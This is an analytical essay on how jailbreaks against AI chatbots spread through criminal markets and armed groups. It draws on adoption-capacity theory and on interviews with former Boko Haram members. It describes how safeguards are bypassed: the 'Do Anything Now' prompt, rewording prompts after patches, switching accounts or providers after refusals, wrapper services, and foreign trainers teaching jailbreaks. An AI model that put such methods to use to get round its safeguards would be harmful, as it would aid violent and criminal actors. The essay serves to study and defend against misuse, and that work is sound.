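# How jailbreak know-how spreads through organisations and networks of malicious users

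## What a jailbreak is and who passes one on

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so that it gives help its developer built it to refuse. These large language models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks for users. Their developers add safeguards, which are meant to stop them from helping with weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and other harms. People began trading ways around these safeguards as soon as ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Users could attach one early prompt, "Do Anything Now", to almost any forbidden question and get an answer, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In June 2026, after learning of one reported jailbreak, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, which was only days old, and its developer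 Anthropic took the model offline until 1 July.

A person who wants to misuse a model can get a jailbreak from someone else, learn the method from them, or have them type the request. If most misuse depends on such help, a developer can prevent much of it by finding the few people who give it. Otherwise, the developer has to deal with each user separately.

### Three layers of safeguards

Most people use hosted models, which run on computers the developer controls and which users reach through an app or a programming connection (an API). This gives the developer three places to stop misuse, and *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes work on all three.

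Trained refusal is behaviour the developer builds into the model during training, so that the model declines harmful requests without any outside check.

Filters, also called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that screen requests to the model and its answers during the conversation, and block those that look dangerous. They sometimes block harmless requests and miss dangerous ones, so Anthropic set the filters on Fable 5 to block a wide band of requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this band a "safety margin" and explains it in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filters therefore block some legitimate requests from ordinary users, but a jailbreak that gets just slightly past them reaches only material in the margin.

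The developer acts against accounts later, after looking for patterns across many conversations, and may warn the user or close the account. It also tries to stop people from opening fraudulent accounts. Some misuse is visible only in these patterns, because each request in a series can look innocent even when the series does not. Anthropic therefore summarises individual exchanges and analyses the summaries together.

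A jailbreak targets a model's trained refusals and filters. It does not affect the user's account, and the exchange can remain in the developer's records, where an investigator may find it later. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance is probably out of reach for any developer at present, so it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect and shut down the ones that succeed. It requires 30 days' retention of customer data on Fable 5 for that purpose.

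A jailbreak also adds nothing to what the model can do, and many jailbreaks unlock very little of it. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one works across a class of harmful requests. In its ranking of safeguards, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Universal jailbreaks matter most for the spread of know-how because one can serve many people with different aims.

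### Recipe, skill and access

One person may pass another a recipe, a skill or access. A recipe is the prompt itself, or instructions exact enough to follow without understanding why they work. Anyone can copy it in seconds. The skill is finding a new recipe or repairing one that has stopped working, and people learn it by practice or from a teacher. Access means an account that still works.

Anthropic drew a similar distinction between recipe and skill in a draft scale for jailbreak severity, published in July 2026. One score measures how easily an attacker can obtain the recipe, from zero for a technique that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, to the maximum for anything already public. Another measures how much effort and expertise with language models an attack still requires once the attacker has the recipe. Anthropic treats knowledge of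 the subject separately from both. Competent hackers who are bad at jailbreaks have a reason to work with gifted jailbreakers, who may not be able to tell a working exploit from a useless one.

CNAS proposes a comparable measure called diffusion. At the low end, a single sophisticated team can reproduce the jailbreak. At the next level, moderately capable groups share methods among themselves. Then someone publishes the technique, and finally someone publishes the prompt itself. A reader needs some skill to turn a published technique into a working prompt, but almost none to paste in a published prompt.

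Access is valuable in itself because some accounts have fewer safeguards than others. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it gives some users access to models without the classifiers it built to block uses of concern. It later released Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations. Anyone who got hold of an account like that would have much less need for a jailbreak.

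### Why recipes expire and skill lasts

Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that led to the export controls. Within three weeks of the government's order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also made the model refuse more harmless coding requests. Someone who had only copied the researchers' prompt would have been left without a working jailbreak, but the researchers would still have known how to look for another.

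An older experiment also found that most jailbreak prompts stopped working reliably after updates, but that slight rewording restored the best of them. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online over a year and tested them as OpenAI updated ChatGPT. On the version of 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than one time in ten. The researchers then changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, and the success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

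In 2023, repairing a jailbreak was easy enough that a follower might have managed it by trial and error. It has since become much harder on the best-defended models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has found weaknesses in every system it has examined, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, described a rise from ten minutes to seven hours of professionals' time over a similar period.

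0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reports that eleven techniques already in the firm's catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release. 0DIN runs a bug-bounty business and gains from such findings, and Anthropic maintained that the jailbreaks reported up to the end of June were minor. Even so, the finding suggests that old techniques can keep working on new models. Some developers are also slow to respond to reports of jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, says that Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, in October 2025 and got only an automated reply.

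Whether followers keep needing an expert depends on how long recipes last and how hard they are to repair. Suppose a group's recipe fails every month. If no member can repair it, the group needs twelve new recipes a year and stays dependent on whoever supplies them. If a teacher shows the members how to repair it, they need that teacher only once. If the recipe never fails, they need a supplier only once, even if they never learn to make repairs.

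But software can replace part of the skill. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known techniques and ran it against four leading models. It found universal jailbreaks for two of them for under $300 each. It found none for the other two, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one with the toolkit would cost an attacker more than $14,000. Human expertise still helped, increasing the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

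High cost protects a model much better when jailbreak know-how is not shared, since $14,000 spread over a thousand users comes to only $14 each. (FAR.AI cautions that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its own tools, and are not market prices.) Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, gave a common defence of imperfect safeguards in a remark that appears in Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*. He argued that a jailbreak which takes enough effort will deter a lot of people. That is true of people who work alone, but once one person has made the effort, others can use the result.

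### The people in the chain

Six roles recur in accounts of how jailbreaks move. One person may fill several of them.

- The discoverer finds a recipe that works. Discoverers include hobbyists, academics and paid testers as well as criminals, and they can report what they find, publish it or sell it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that poor reporting channels and sweeping secrecy agreements push some of them away from reporting.
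- The trainer teaches others the skill, or at least how to use a recipe properly.
- The specialist intermediary uses the model on behalf of others, who never touch it themselves. The Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has specialised AI units as well as internal training, according to research by Antonia Juelich that ADF Magazine quotes.
- The wrapper operator sells a service that passes customers' requests to someone else's model with a jailbreak already applied. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports on one commercial hacking tool built in this way.
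- The access reseller sells stolen, shared or fraudulently opened accounts, or the API keys that let software use a model.
- The end user wants the model's help for some harmful purpose and may know nothing about jailbreaks.

The trainer and the specialist intermediary can look alike from outside, since both are the person a group turns to for AI. But a good trainer passes on the skill, so the group needs the trainer less with every pupil and survives the trainer's arrest. An intermediary keeps the skill, so the group loses its use of the model when the intermediary goes. Wrapper operators also keep the skill, and their customers pay so that they don't have to learn it themselves.

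### Open-weight models

All of this assumes a hosted model. Users can also get harmful help without jailbreaking a hosted service by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on a private machine. The developer cannot see the conversations and has no account to close, and the user can switch off any filters. The model keeps its trained refusals, but they are weak protection. Davies put open-weight models at about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. A user who removes the refusals can also pass on the altered copy, which keeps working because the original developer cannot patch it, and which recipients can run without an account.

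Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, gives two reasons why attackers jailbreak hosted models instead of switching to open ones. Open models trail the best closed ones, most of all on the hardest technical tasks, and switching takes effort and technical ability that many people lack. Klempner, who works for the trust-and-safety company Alice, adds that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles, though such an exact ratio deserves some caution.

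The advantage of closed models also depends on the task. Anthropic checked the software flaws that the Amazon report described Fable 5 finding, and several weaker models could find them too, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese line of open-weight models. For tasks of that difficulty, jailbreaking the strongest hosted model gains an attacker very little.

### The central question in testable form

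Klempner's evidence favours the view that most malicious users manage alone, rather than depend on a few skilled people for jailbreaks. In February 2026, Alice's testers posed as lone actors and used only conversation and persuasion on several leading models. Specialists judged some of the answers both dangerous and usable. Klempner distinguishes this from a "technical" jailbreak, but it is still a jailbreak, because the models gave help that their safeguards should have stopped. The result casts doubt on the need for an expert, but the testers probe models for a living, so it does not show what an untrained person would achieve.

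Each kind of evidence should look different depending on which answer is right.

| Evidence | If a few skilled people supply the many | If most users manage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Members name a particular teacher or unit, and get stuck when it is unavailable | Members describe working out their own methods |
| Forums | A small core writes and repairs prompts; the rest copy them and ask for new ones | Many accounts post their own variants and repairs |
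| Markets | Customers pay repeatedly, for upkeep as much as for the prompt | Little trade, or single purchases at falling prices |
| Account records | A few accounts carry much of the misuse, or the same prompts turn up in many accounts | Misuse is scattered over unconnected accounts with differing methods |

A third possibility is that a few people write the recipes and everyone else copies them freely, with no lasting tie between writers and copiers. On a forum this would look much like dependence on experts, because both involve few authors and many readers. Users' behaviour in the days after a patch should show which is happening. Dependent users stop or go back to their supplier, while users who have learned the skill repair the recipes themselves. Users who copy freely without learning the skill can continue only as long as someone keeps posting replacements.

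Account records need particular care because accounts don't correspond one to one with people. A wrapper service may send the requests of hundreds of customers through one account, which makes misuse look more concentrated than the demand behind it, while a single operator with dozens of accounts makes it look more dispersed. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* raises the question, in connection with Juelich's findings, of whether safeguards hold against trained networks with technical support and multiple accounts. Use of open-weight models on private machines leaves no trace in a provider's records, so evidence about it has to come from interviews, forums and markets.

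## Theories of how armed groups and criminals take up new techniques

Researchers were studying how violent groups and criminals take up new techniques long before chatbots existed. Some focus on the money and reorganisation a technique requires, while others focus on the practice it takes or how easily people can buy the tools. These theories lead to different predictions about who will learn to jailbreak a model and who will keep relying on someone else.

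### Money and reorganisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory in his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that armies and armed groups can rarely adopt a new way of fighting just because they have heard about it. They must also be able to pay for it and reorganise around it.

Horowitz calls the money that an innovation requires its financial intensity. It depends mostly on the cost of each unit, and it is lower when civilians use the same technology, as the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* explains. Organisational capital is a group's ability to change its routines, and Horowitz measures it in three ways:

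- Critical task focus is how broadly an organisation defines its job. In Vietnam the US Army put such weight on overwhelming firepower that it struggled to learn counterinsurgency.
- Experimentation is how much an organisation spends on trying new things. Researchers can find this in a military's budget but seldom have such records for a militant group.
- Organisational age matters because members of an old organisation have built their standing on its established methods and can block a change.

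Horowitz said in an interview, CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), that costly innovations tend to "help the rich get richer". Innovations that require major reorganisation can hurt the leading powers, because the routines that made them strong hold them back. His four main cases differ in both cost and the amount of reorganisation required.

| Money needed | Reorganisation needed | Case | Result |
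|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Aircraft carrier warfare | Very few states adopt it, and the leader stays ahead for a long time |
| High | Low | Nuclear weapons | The gap widens between major powers and other states |
| Medium | Medium | Battleships | A newcomer such as Germany can gain on the leader |
| Low | High | Suicide bombing | Poor groups can afford it, but young and flexible ones adopt it most readily |

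None of these cases involves an innovation that is both cheap and requires little reorganisation. Horowitz's theory implies that such an innovation should spread fastest and give its first users only a brief advantage. A jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chatbot seems to be an innovation of this kind.

The Yale reviewer warns that organisational capital is defined so loosely that the theory can become circular, with a group's adoption of an innovation used as evidence of the capacity that is supposed to explain it. Horowitz tries to avoid this by measuring capacity as it stood before the innovation appeared. Anyone who applies the theory to jailbreaks must likewise judge a group's age, breadth and habit of experiment without looking at its use of AI.

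### The spread of suicide bombing

Suicide bombing is the closest of the four cases to jailbreaking, since it is cheap and militants adopted it. Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, cites an estimate that the materials for one bomb cost $150. The hard part was organisational, because groups had to recruit people who would kill themselves, train them differently from other fighters and keep replacing them.

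Horowitz began with 823 terrorist groups from a database that the RAND Corporation and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism had compiled for the years 1968 to 2006. Some of these groups may never have really existed, so he kept only the 233 that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. Forty-one of them had used suicide bombing. He then used logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to find which traits went with adoption. In simplified form, his model was:

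log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × age + c × tie to al-Qaeda + other factors

Here p is the probability that a group used suicide bombing, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Age is the number of years from the group's founding to 2006. A group counted as tied to al-Qaeda if there was evidence of a strong link, including shared members and planning. The other factors covered the group's motives and region.

Horowitz estimated b at −0.048, so the odds of adoption fell by about 5% with each extra year of age. He estimated c at 1.87, so the odds were about 6.5 times as high for groups with a tie to al-Qaeda.

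When Horowitz separated religious from non-religious groups, a group's age made a clear difference only among the religious ones. Their estimated probability of adoption was 50 to 60% in their first five years, 27% at fifteen years and 15% at twenty-two. Non-religious groups stayed below 10% at every age. He argues that religious networks carried the know-how from group to group, while many non-religious groups never had direct contact with anyone who could teach them.

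Nearly every group that adopted suicide bombing had some connection to an earlier adopter, and Hezbollah and al-Qaeda acted as hubs. Hezbollah began the first sustained campaign in Lebanon in the early 1980s, and Palestinian groups, Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers and al-Qaeda learned from it. Al-Qaeda then became the source for jihadist groups around the world. It already had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s, but Osama bin Laden still sent commanders to study Hezbollah's 1983 bombing of a US Marine barracks, despite the religious differences between the two groups.

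Some groups also learned from a distance, which Horowitz calls indirect diffusion. Hamas, for example, took up similar tactics after reading reports of the Tamil Tigers' suicide vest. Contact did not always lead to adoption, however. Colombia's FARC reportedly tried suicide bombing and failed.

A group might also decide to adopt a technique and then look for a teacher, so that the tie results from the decision rather than causing it. Horowitz accepts this, but replies that groups would not seek help unless the technique involved tacit knowledge. This reply is convincing for suicide bombing but weaker for jailbreaks, because someone may ask a friend for a working prompt just to save an evening's effort.

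### Doubts about the age effect

Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and found that it does not support adoption-capacity theory. They defended their criticisms in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

Horowitz's measure of age is a problem because it ignores how long a group lasted. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted a single year counts as 23 years old, while one that formed in 2005 and lasted a single year counts as one. The older group had no more time to become bureaucratic, but the newer one formed when suicide bombing was famous. Eighteen of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some founders may have wanted to use the tactic from the start.

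Horowitz answered that his theory is about whether a group existed before the innovation appeared. Gilli and Gilli replied that this measures the conditions in which a group formed and is a weak measure of its flexibility.

They also object that Horowitz treats every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to do so. When they added a measure of how much a group stood to gain, based on the number of armoured vehicles in its enemy's army, the theory's key variable was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz doubts this measure, since suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as bases and police stations. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* offers a different explanation, in which a collectivist culture makes some groups more open to the tactic.

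The same problems would affect a study of jailbreaks. A group that formed in 2024 has had chatbots available from the start, and its members may be young. If newer groups used AI more, the cause could be their members' habits rather than a flexible organisation. Researchers would have to compare groups whose members had similar exposure to AI.

Researchers studying why some groups have not adopted a technique would also have to ask whether those groups wanted to use it. After the Islamic State's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter shared a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter, and others argued over whether their religion allowed such tools. Broekaert and Clarke report in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that supporters blurred the presenter's face in later videos.

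### Manuals and practice

Horowitz's finding about ties does not depend on how he counted age, and research on how militants learn helps to explain it. Broekaert and Clarke describe two similar distinctions. Brian Jackson, who studied terrorist groups for RAND, distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge. For a 3D-printed weapon, the manual is explicit knowledge and the feel for printing and testing is tacit. Michael Kenney distinguishes abstract technical knowledge from practical knowledge, and considers the practical kind far more valuable to militants.

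Groups can lose tacit knowledge when the members who hold it die. The Islamic State's engineers became very good at building vehicle bombs through years of trial and error in Iraq and Syria. The bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of these engineers had been killed. If jailbreaking also depends on tacit knowledge, a group that loses its trainer should get worse at using AI even if it keeps every prompt the trainer wrote.

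Written advice can also circulate among people with little skill. In June 2025 the magazine of the Islamic State's Afghan branch called the use of AI a personal religious duty, but soon retracted the claim. Its two bulletins on AI recommended tools and gave security tips, but Broekaert and Clarke judged that the writers had only a shallow understanding of the technology.

An old organisation can learn well when a new technique suits it. Jackson's RAND case study of the Provisional IRA, on which Horowitz draws, describes a group that judged its operations partly by whether its own volunteers survived, a test suicide bombing could not pass. But the group studied the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Basque group ETA when it reorganised in the 1970s, and it was excellent at improving its existing methods. By the same reasoning, an old group should have no trouble giving a chatbot to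 its existing propaganda team.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that people can learn operational skills in conflict zones that they cannot get from open AI sources, such as how to evade countermeasures. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. However, the attacks had already multiplied before those reports appeared, so the figures do not show that training in Ukraine caused the rise. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang add that only human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread this way so far.

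Practising a jailbreak is much easier than practising with bombs or drones. A failed prompt loses the user a few seconds and, at worst, an account. The user can see at once whether the model refused, and can try again from anywhere with an internet connection. A teacher can speed this up, but a patient beginner can get a lot of practice alone. It is harder to tell whether the model's answer is correct, and a beginner may still need an expert in the subject for that.

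### Tools that anyone can buy

Other theories focus on the tool rather than the group. In her theory of lethal empowerment, Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that violent groups and individuals favour technologies that are cheap, easy to get, simple to use, easy to conceal and adaptable to many purposes. Consumer chatbots have nearly all of these traits.

In an article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Glazzard combines Cronin's list with a similar one from Clarke and Newman and reduces them to three criteria: what a tool can do, how easily terrorists can get and use it, and what effect it has. He points out that nobody has tested either list against evidence.

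Glazzard also uses affordance theory, which comes from psychology. An affordance is something a user can do with a tool, whether or not its designer intended it. A hidden affordance is a use that is not obvious. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA discovered that a Swiss pocket timer made to remind drivers about parking meters worked well in bombs. A false affordance is a use that a tool appears to offer but does not.

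A user who gets a confident but wrong answer from a jailbroken model has found a false affordance and may not realise it. Glazzard concludes that terrorists can easily get generative AI and that it makes some of their work more efficient, but finds limited evidence that it gives them new abilities.

These theories explain why militants would try AI, but they explain less well why some would keep using it successfully while others gave up. Every group can get the same chatbots, so differences between groups must come from factors such as skill, contacts or motivation.

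### Crime for profit

Diffusion research, which the sociologist Everett Rogers made famous with *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), describes how new things spread through a population. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, in which a few risk-takers go first, the majority joins quickly, and the last adopters come slowly. Rogers argued that innovations spread faster when people can try them easily and see them work for others. A jailbreak prompt meets both conditions, as anyone can test it in a minute and post the result. Criminals who want money can also buy techniques from one another more easily than militants can.

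Research on cybercrime helps explain who would maintain the prompt once it stops working, which Rogers's model does not. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how hacking changed from a craft into a service industry. In the 1990s, beginners used tools they did not understand, written by more skilled hackers. A market then developed for help with setting up and running these tools. Eventually, selling the tool and the help together as a service became more profitable, and many buyers no longer handled the tool at all. Wrapper services now sell jailbreaks in the same way.

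Hughes and colleagues also set out a model by Anderson and colleagues, who treat new kinds of cybercrime much like start-up businesses. Its six stages fit a trade in jailbreaks fairly well:

1. Certain preconditions must exist. Here, these are capable models that anyone can use over the internet.
2. Newcomers must overcome barriers to entry, such as the skill to write a jailbreak and the means to open accounts.
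3. Entrepreneurs look for ways to grow. They might sell prompts, lessons, accounts or a finished service.
4. Bottlenecks slow them down. A seller needs a constant supply of accounts, a way to take payment and someone to answer complaints.
5. Growth depends on defenders being absent or ineffective. A developer that patches prompts and closes accounts quickly can stop a seller at this point.
6. The market eventually becomes saturated, for instance when free prompts and rival sellers drive prices down.

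The model is useful because skill appears in only one of its six stages. A mediocre jailbreaker with a good supply of accounts may succeed as a seller where a more skilled one without them fails.

Hughes and colleagues add that the cybercrime underground rarely invents new technology. It has little money for research and mostly adapts what companies, academics and governments have already made. The jailbreaks criminals use should therefore often come from researchers and hobbyists.

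### Scoring jailbreak know-how

To apply adoption-capacity theory, an analyst has to score a technique on its cost and on how much organisational capacity it requires. Research on learning adds a score for how much tacit knowledge the technique involves. Jailbreaks also need a score for how quickly they stop working, since developers can patch a prompt within weeks. The scores depend heavily on what a user is trying to do.

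| | Suicide bombing | One request to a weakly defended model | Regular use of a well-defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very low | Almost nothing | Low to moderate, and lower for each user if many share a recipe |
| Organisational demand | High | None | Moderate |
| Tacit content | High | Low | Low for pasting a prompt, high for repairing one |
| Speed of decay | Slow | Slow | Fast, once the developer learns of the recipe |

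Cost is unlikely to stop an organised group. Many armed groups and criminal businesses can afford even the $14,000 or more that FAR.AI estimated for the hardest models it tested. A person acting alone may find it much harder to pay.

Organisational demand is more disputed. The argument for scoring it at zero is that a chatbot is a cheap consumer product that people can use without a training camp or a new chain of command. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes AI as letting less-trained people do work that once required experts. According to Indian investigators, a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb. Glazzard cites an experiment in which direct requests for material useful to terrorists worked almost as often as jailbreaks.

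Open-weight models strengthen this case. In May 2026 the website Hugging Face offered 368,944 text-generation models for download, and CSIS says many independent developers have had little incentive to add safeguards.

Suicide bombing was cheap, but most militant groups never took it up. Horowitz makes a related point about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He expects commercial AI to spread quickly among the world's militaries, but thinks its effect will depend on how they use it. Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and at first thought of its planes as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields and changed naval warfare.

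A group that wants to use a well-defended model every week needs someone to notice when a prompt fails, find another, replace closed accounts, check the answers and keep careless members from exposing everyone else. These tasks require a routine and at least one person with time to learn. They are still far less demanding than persuading members to kill themselves. Critics dispute the age effect that Horowitz found for suicide bombing, but even if it is real, it would probably be much weaker here.

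The objection therefore holds for single requests, weak safeguards and open-weight models that are good enough for the task. Adoption capacity matters when a group wants reliable help from a model whose developer keeps changing the safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled cybercriminals got little use from AI coding tools, which is some evidence that cheap access alone does not make people capable.

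### When it pays to learn

How fast recipes decay should affect whether a group learns the skill or keeps paying for it. Suppose that learning to repair jailbreaks takes L hours, that each repair then takes r hours, and that buying a replacement costs as much as p hours of work. If recipes fail n times, learning is cheaper when:

L + n × r < n × p, or n > L / (p − r)

Suppose learning takes 40 hours, a repair then takes 2, and a replacement costs the equivalent of 10 hours' work. Learning breaks even after five failures. A group whose recipe fails monthly would make up the time in five months, while someone with a single project would do better to buy. These numbers are invented to illustrate what pushes users towards learning or buying.

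Stronger safeguards make repairs slower. If each repair took seven hours instead of two, and the price stayed the same, learning would be worthwhile only if the group expected at least fourteen failures. If a repair took longer than ten hours, learning would never be worthwhile. Prices might rise as well, but a seller can spread the work of one repair over many customers. Better safeguards could therefore make users more dependent on brokers and drive away those who cannot afford them.

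A good teacher has the opposite effect, because teaching reduces L. Large groups also have more reason to learn, since one trained member can make repairs for everyone. This gives a group an economic reason to set up a specialist unit, even if most members could learn the skill themselves.

### Predictions that could fail

Money should have little effect on which organised groups adopt first. Young, flexible groups should have an advantage only where AI requires a group to change how it works, such as by giving a new technical unit a say in planning attacks. Old groups should do just as well in propaganda and translation. The prediction would be wrong if the richest groups led in every kind of work, or if young groups led even in routine work after researchers had allowed for their members' age and exposure to AI. Boko Haram will be a useful test because it is more than twenty years old and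 its former members describe dedicated AI units.

If jailbreak know-how spreads through contact, groups with ties to earlier jailbreak users should start sooner than similar groups without them. Matching prompts would be poor evidence of a tie, since both groups could have copied the same public post. Better evidence would be a group improving suddenly after meeting an experienced one, or both groups making the same unusual mistakes. If isolated groups start just as early and do just as well, contact matters less for jailbreaks than it did for suicide bombing.

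Brokers should matter most to people who regularly use well-defended models. This prediction would be wrong if their broker disappeared and they still found their own ways around the next patch within days.

Brokers should become unnecessary where an open-weight model is good enough for the task, where a developer is slow to patch, or where software can repair broken jailbreaks. Some customers may still pay, which would suggest that they are buying accounts or convenience and could have managed the jailbreak themselves.

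Finally, militants should be more inclined to teach their methods, and criminals to sell finished services. Horowitz notes that militant groups seldom compete directly, so a group loses little by training an ally. A criminal who teaches a customer to repair a jailbreak loses the customer and may gain a rival. But hackers also win status by showing off their skill, and some will give methods away for that reason. The prediction would be wrong if militants mostly rented wrapper services, or if criminals who made their living from jailbreaks routinely taught their buyers to make their own.

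## Interviews with former Boko Haram members

The most detailed account so far of an armed group learning to jailbreak AI models comes from former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that emerged in Nigeria in the early 2000s. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the conflict around the movement has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million. In 2016 the movement split into two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

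Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 former members from both factions. She published the results in July 2026 as *"God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI"*, a title that quotes one of them. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine. Juelich had worked on the movement for almost a decade, but she said in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that it took a lot of trust-building before people would talk.

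The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools they used. They said AI helped them plan attacks, repair weapons, design explosives and work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

### Trainers from abroad

Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives came to their camps several times between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders. HSToday reports that around 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory attended one of these sessions. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a workshop that a former commander recalled from 2023 or 2024. Dozens of members sat around a big screen while visitors they called "the white guys" taught them to use chatbots. The commander said it was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo.

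Chow describes the visitors as likely members of the Islamic State's network. They brought laptops with privacy software already installed and taught the commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak. They also helped set up accounts and later answered questions. ASIS International adds that the Islamic State's operatives gave some of the training online and supplied paid subscriptions over several years.

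The trainers therefore passed on recipes, skill and access together, whereas a prompt on a public forum supplies only a recipe. But if a commander had never seen OpenAI's logo before, much of the teaching was probably about how to use a chatbot. The interviews show that commanders learned from teachers, but not whether they needed teachers for the jailbreaks. In 2023, slightly rewording a failed prompt was often enough to make it work again, so some commanders might have managed the jailbreaks alone.

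JAS also received AI training, through different jihadist contacts. According to HSToday, Juelich thinks armed groups are passing on AI know-how through the contacts they already used to teach one another about weapons, drones and tactics. If so, the trainers could rely on existing visits, trust and channels for sending equipment.

Her report also says that similar training has "likely reached other affiliates" of the Islamic State, because the organisation shares technical skills across its provinces. This is a reasonable guess, but it is less well supported than the account of ISWAP, which comes from former members of the faction.

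### Units that put the questions

Both factions set up dedicated AI units. Former commanders told Juelich that these units had five to 20 members. CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, a repost of an article by The New Humanitarian, says the factions staffed them with trusted people from senior operational and technical roles, such as bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers.

The units put questions to the models and turned the answers into advice for commanders. They also trained commanders and managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State-linked contacts outside Nigeria. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed their questions to a commander or unit member, who asked the model and sent back the answer.

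Ordinary fighters used the unit as a specialist intermediary, while commanders could also get training from it. The choice of staff should have helped with checking the answers, since an experienced bomb-maker is more likely than a skilled jailbreaker to notice a mistake.

It is less clear why the factions kept everyone else away from the models. Perhaps few members had the skill to use them. The leaders may also have worried that careless users would expose the group, or wanted to control what fighters learned. If skill is the limit, the group's use of AI can grow only as fast as its training, whereas the leaders could change a security rule whenever they like.

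HSToday describes tight control over access, which suggests that the group's rules at least partly limited who misused the models. But one former commander attributed the group's success to training, saying that "boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions". Both rules and a lack of training may have limited misuse. A few people did most of it, but this alone does not prove that others were unable to.

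The units should also make the group's know-how harder to destroy. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse when its engineers died at Mosul, but an AI unit has several members who share accounts and can train replacements. Juelich concludes that this arrangement is more durable than any one member's knowledge. The units were still vulnerable because they relied on people abroad for help with accounts and payments.

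### When a model refused

The models sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives, military information and attack planning. Trained members tried to work around these refusals, and sometimes asked the outside trainers for help. They switched accounts if a provider blocked one or it became risky to use. ASIS International reports that they also tried other companies' models when one refused. Former members described the restrictions as manageable.

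Only some of these responses depend on jailbreak know-how. Members ask a trainer for help when they lack the skill to repair a recipe themselves, but they need only a second account, not a jailbreak, to put the same question to a more permissive model. Nobody has published figures on how often the units used each response, so how much the trainers contributed to their success is unknown.

Juelich said in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) that strong safeguards at one provider do not make society safer if other companies neglect theirs. This is slightly overstated, because the best-defended models are often also the most capable, and a user who has to switch may get worse help. But it holds for any question that several models can answer equally well.

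Many of the group's questions would not have triggered a safeguard. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former ISWAP member recalls that the army had dug trenches around its bases, so fighters who had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film asked AI how to do it. After a lot of practice, they could jump the trenches. Juelich accepts that such a question is not necessarily sinister, but she says safeguards should have stopped the group when it asked about explosives, and did not.

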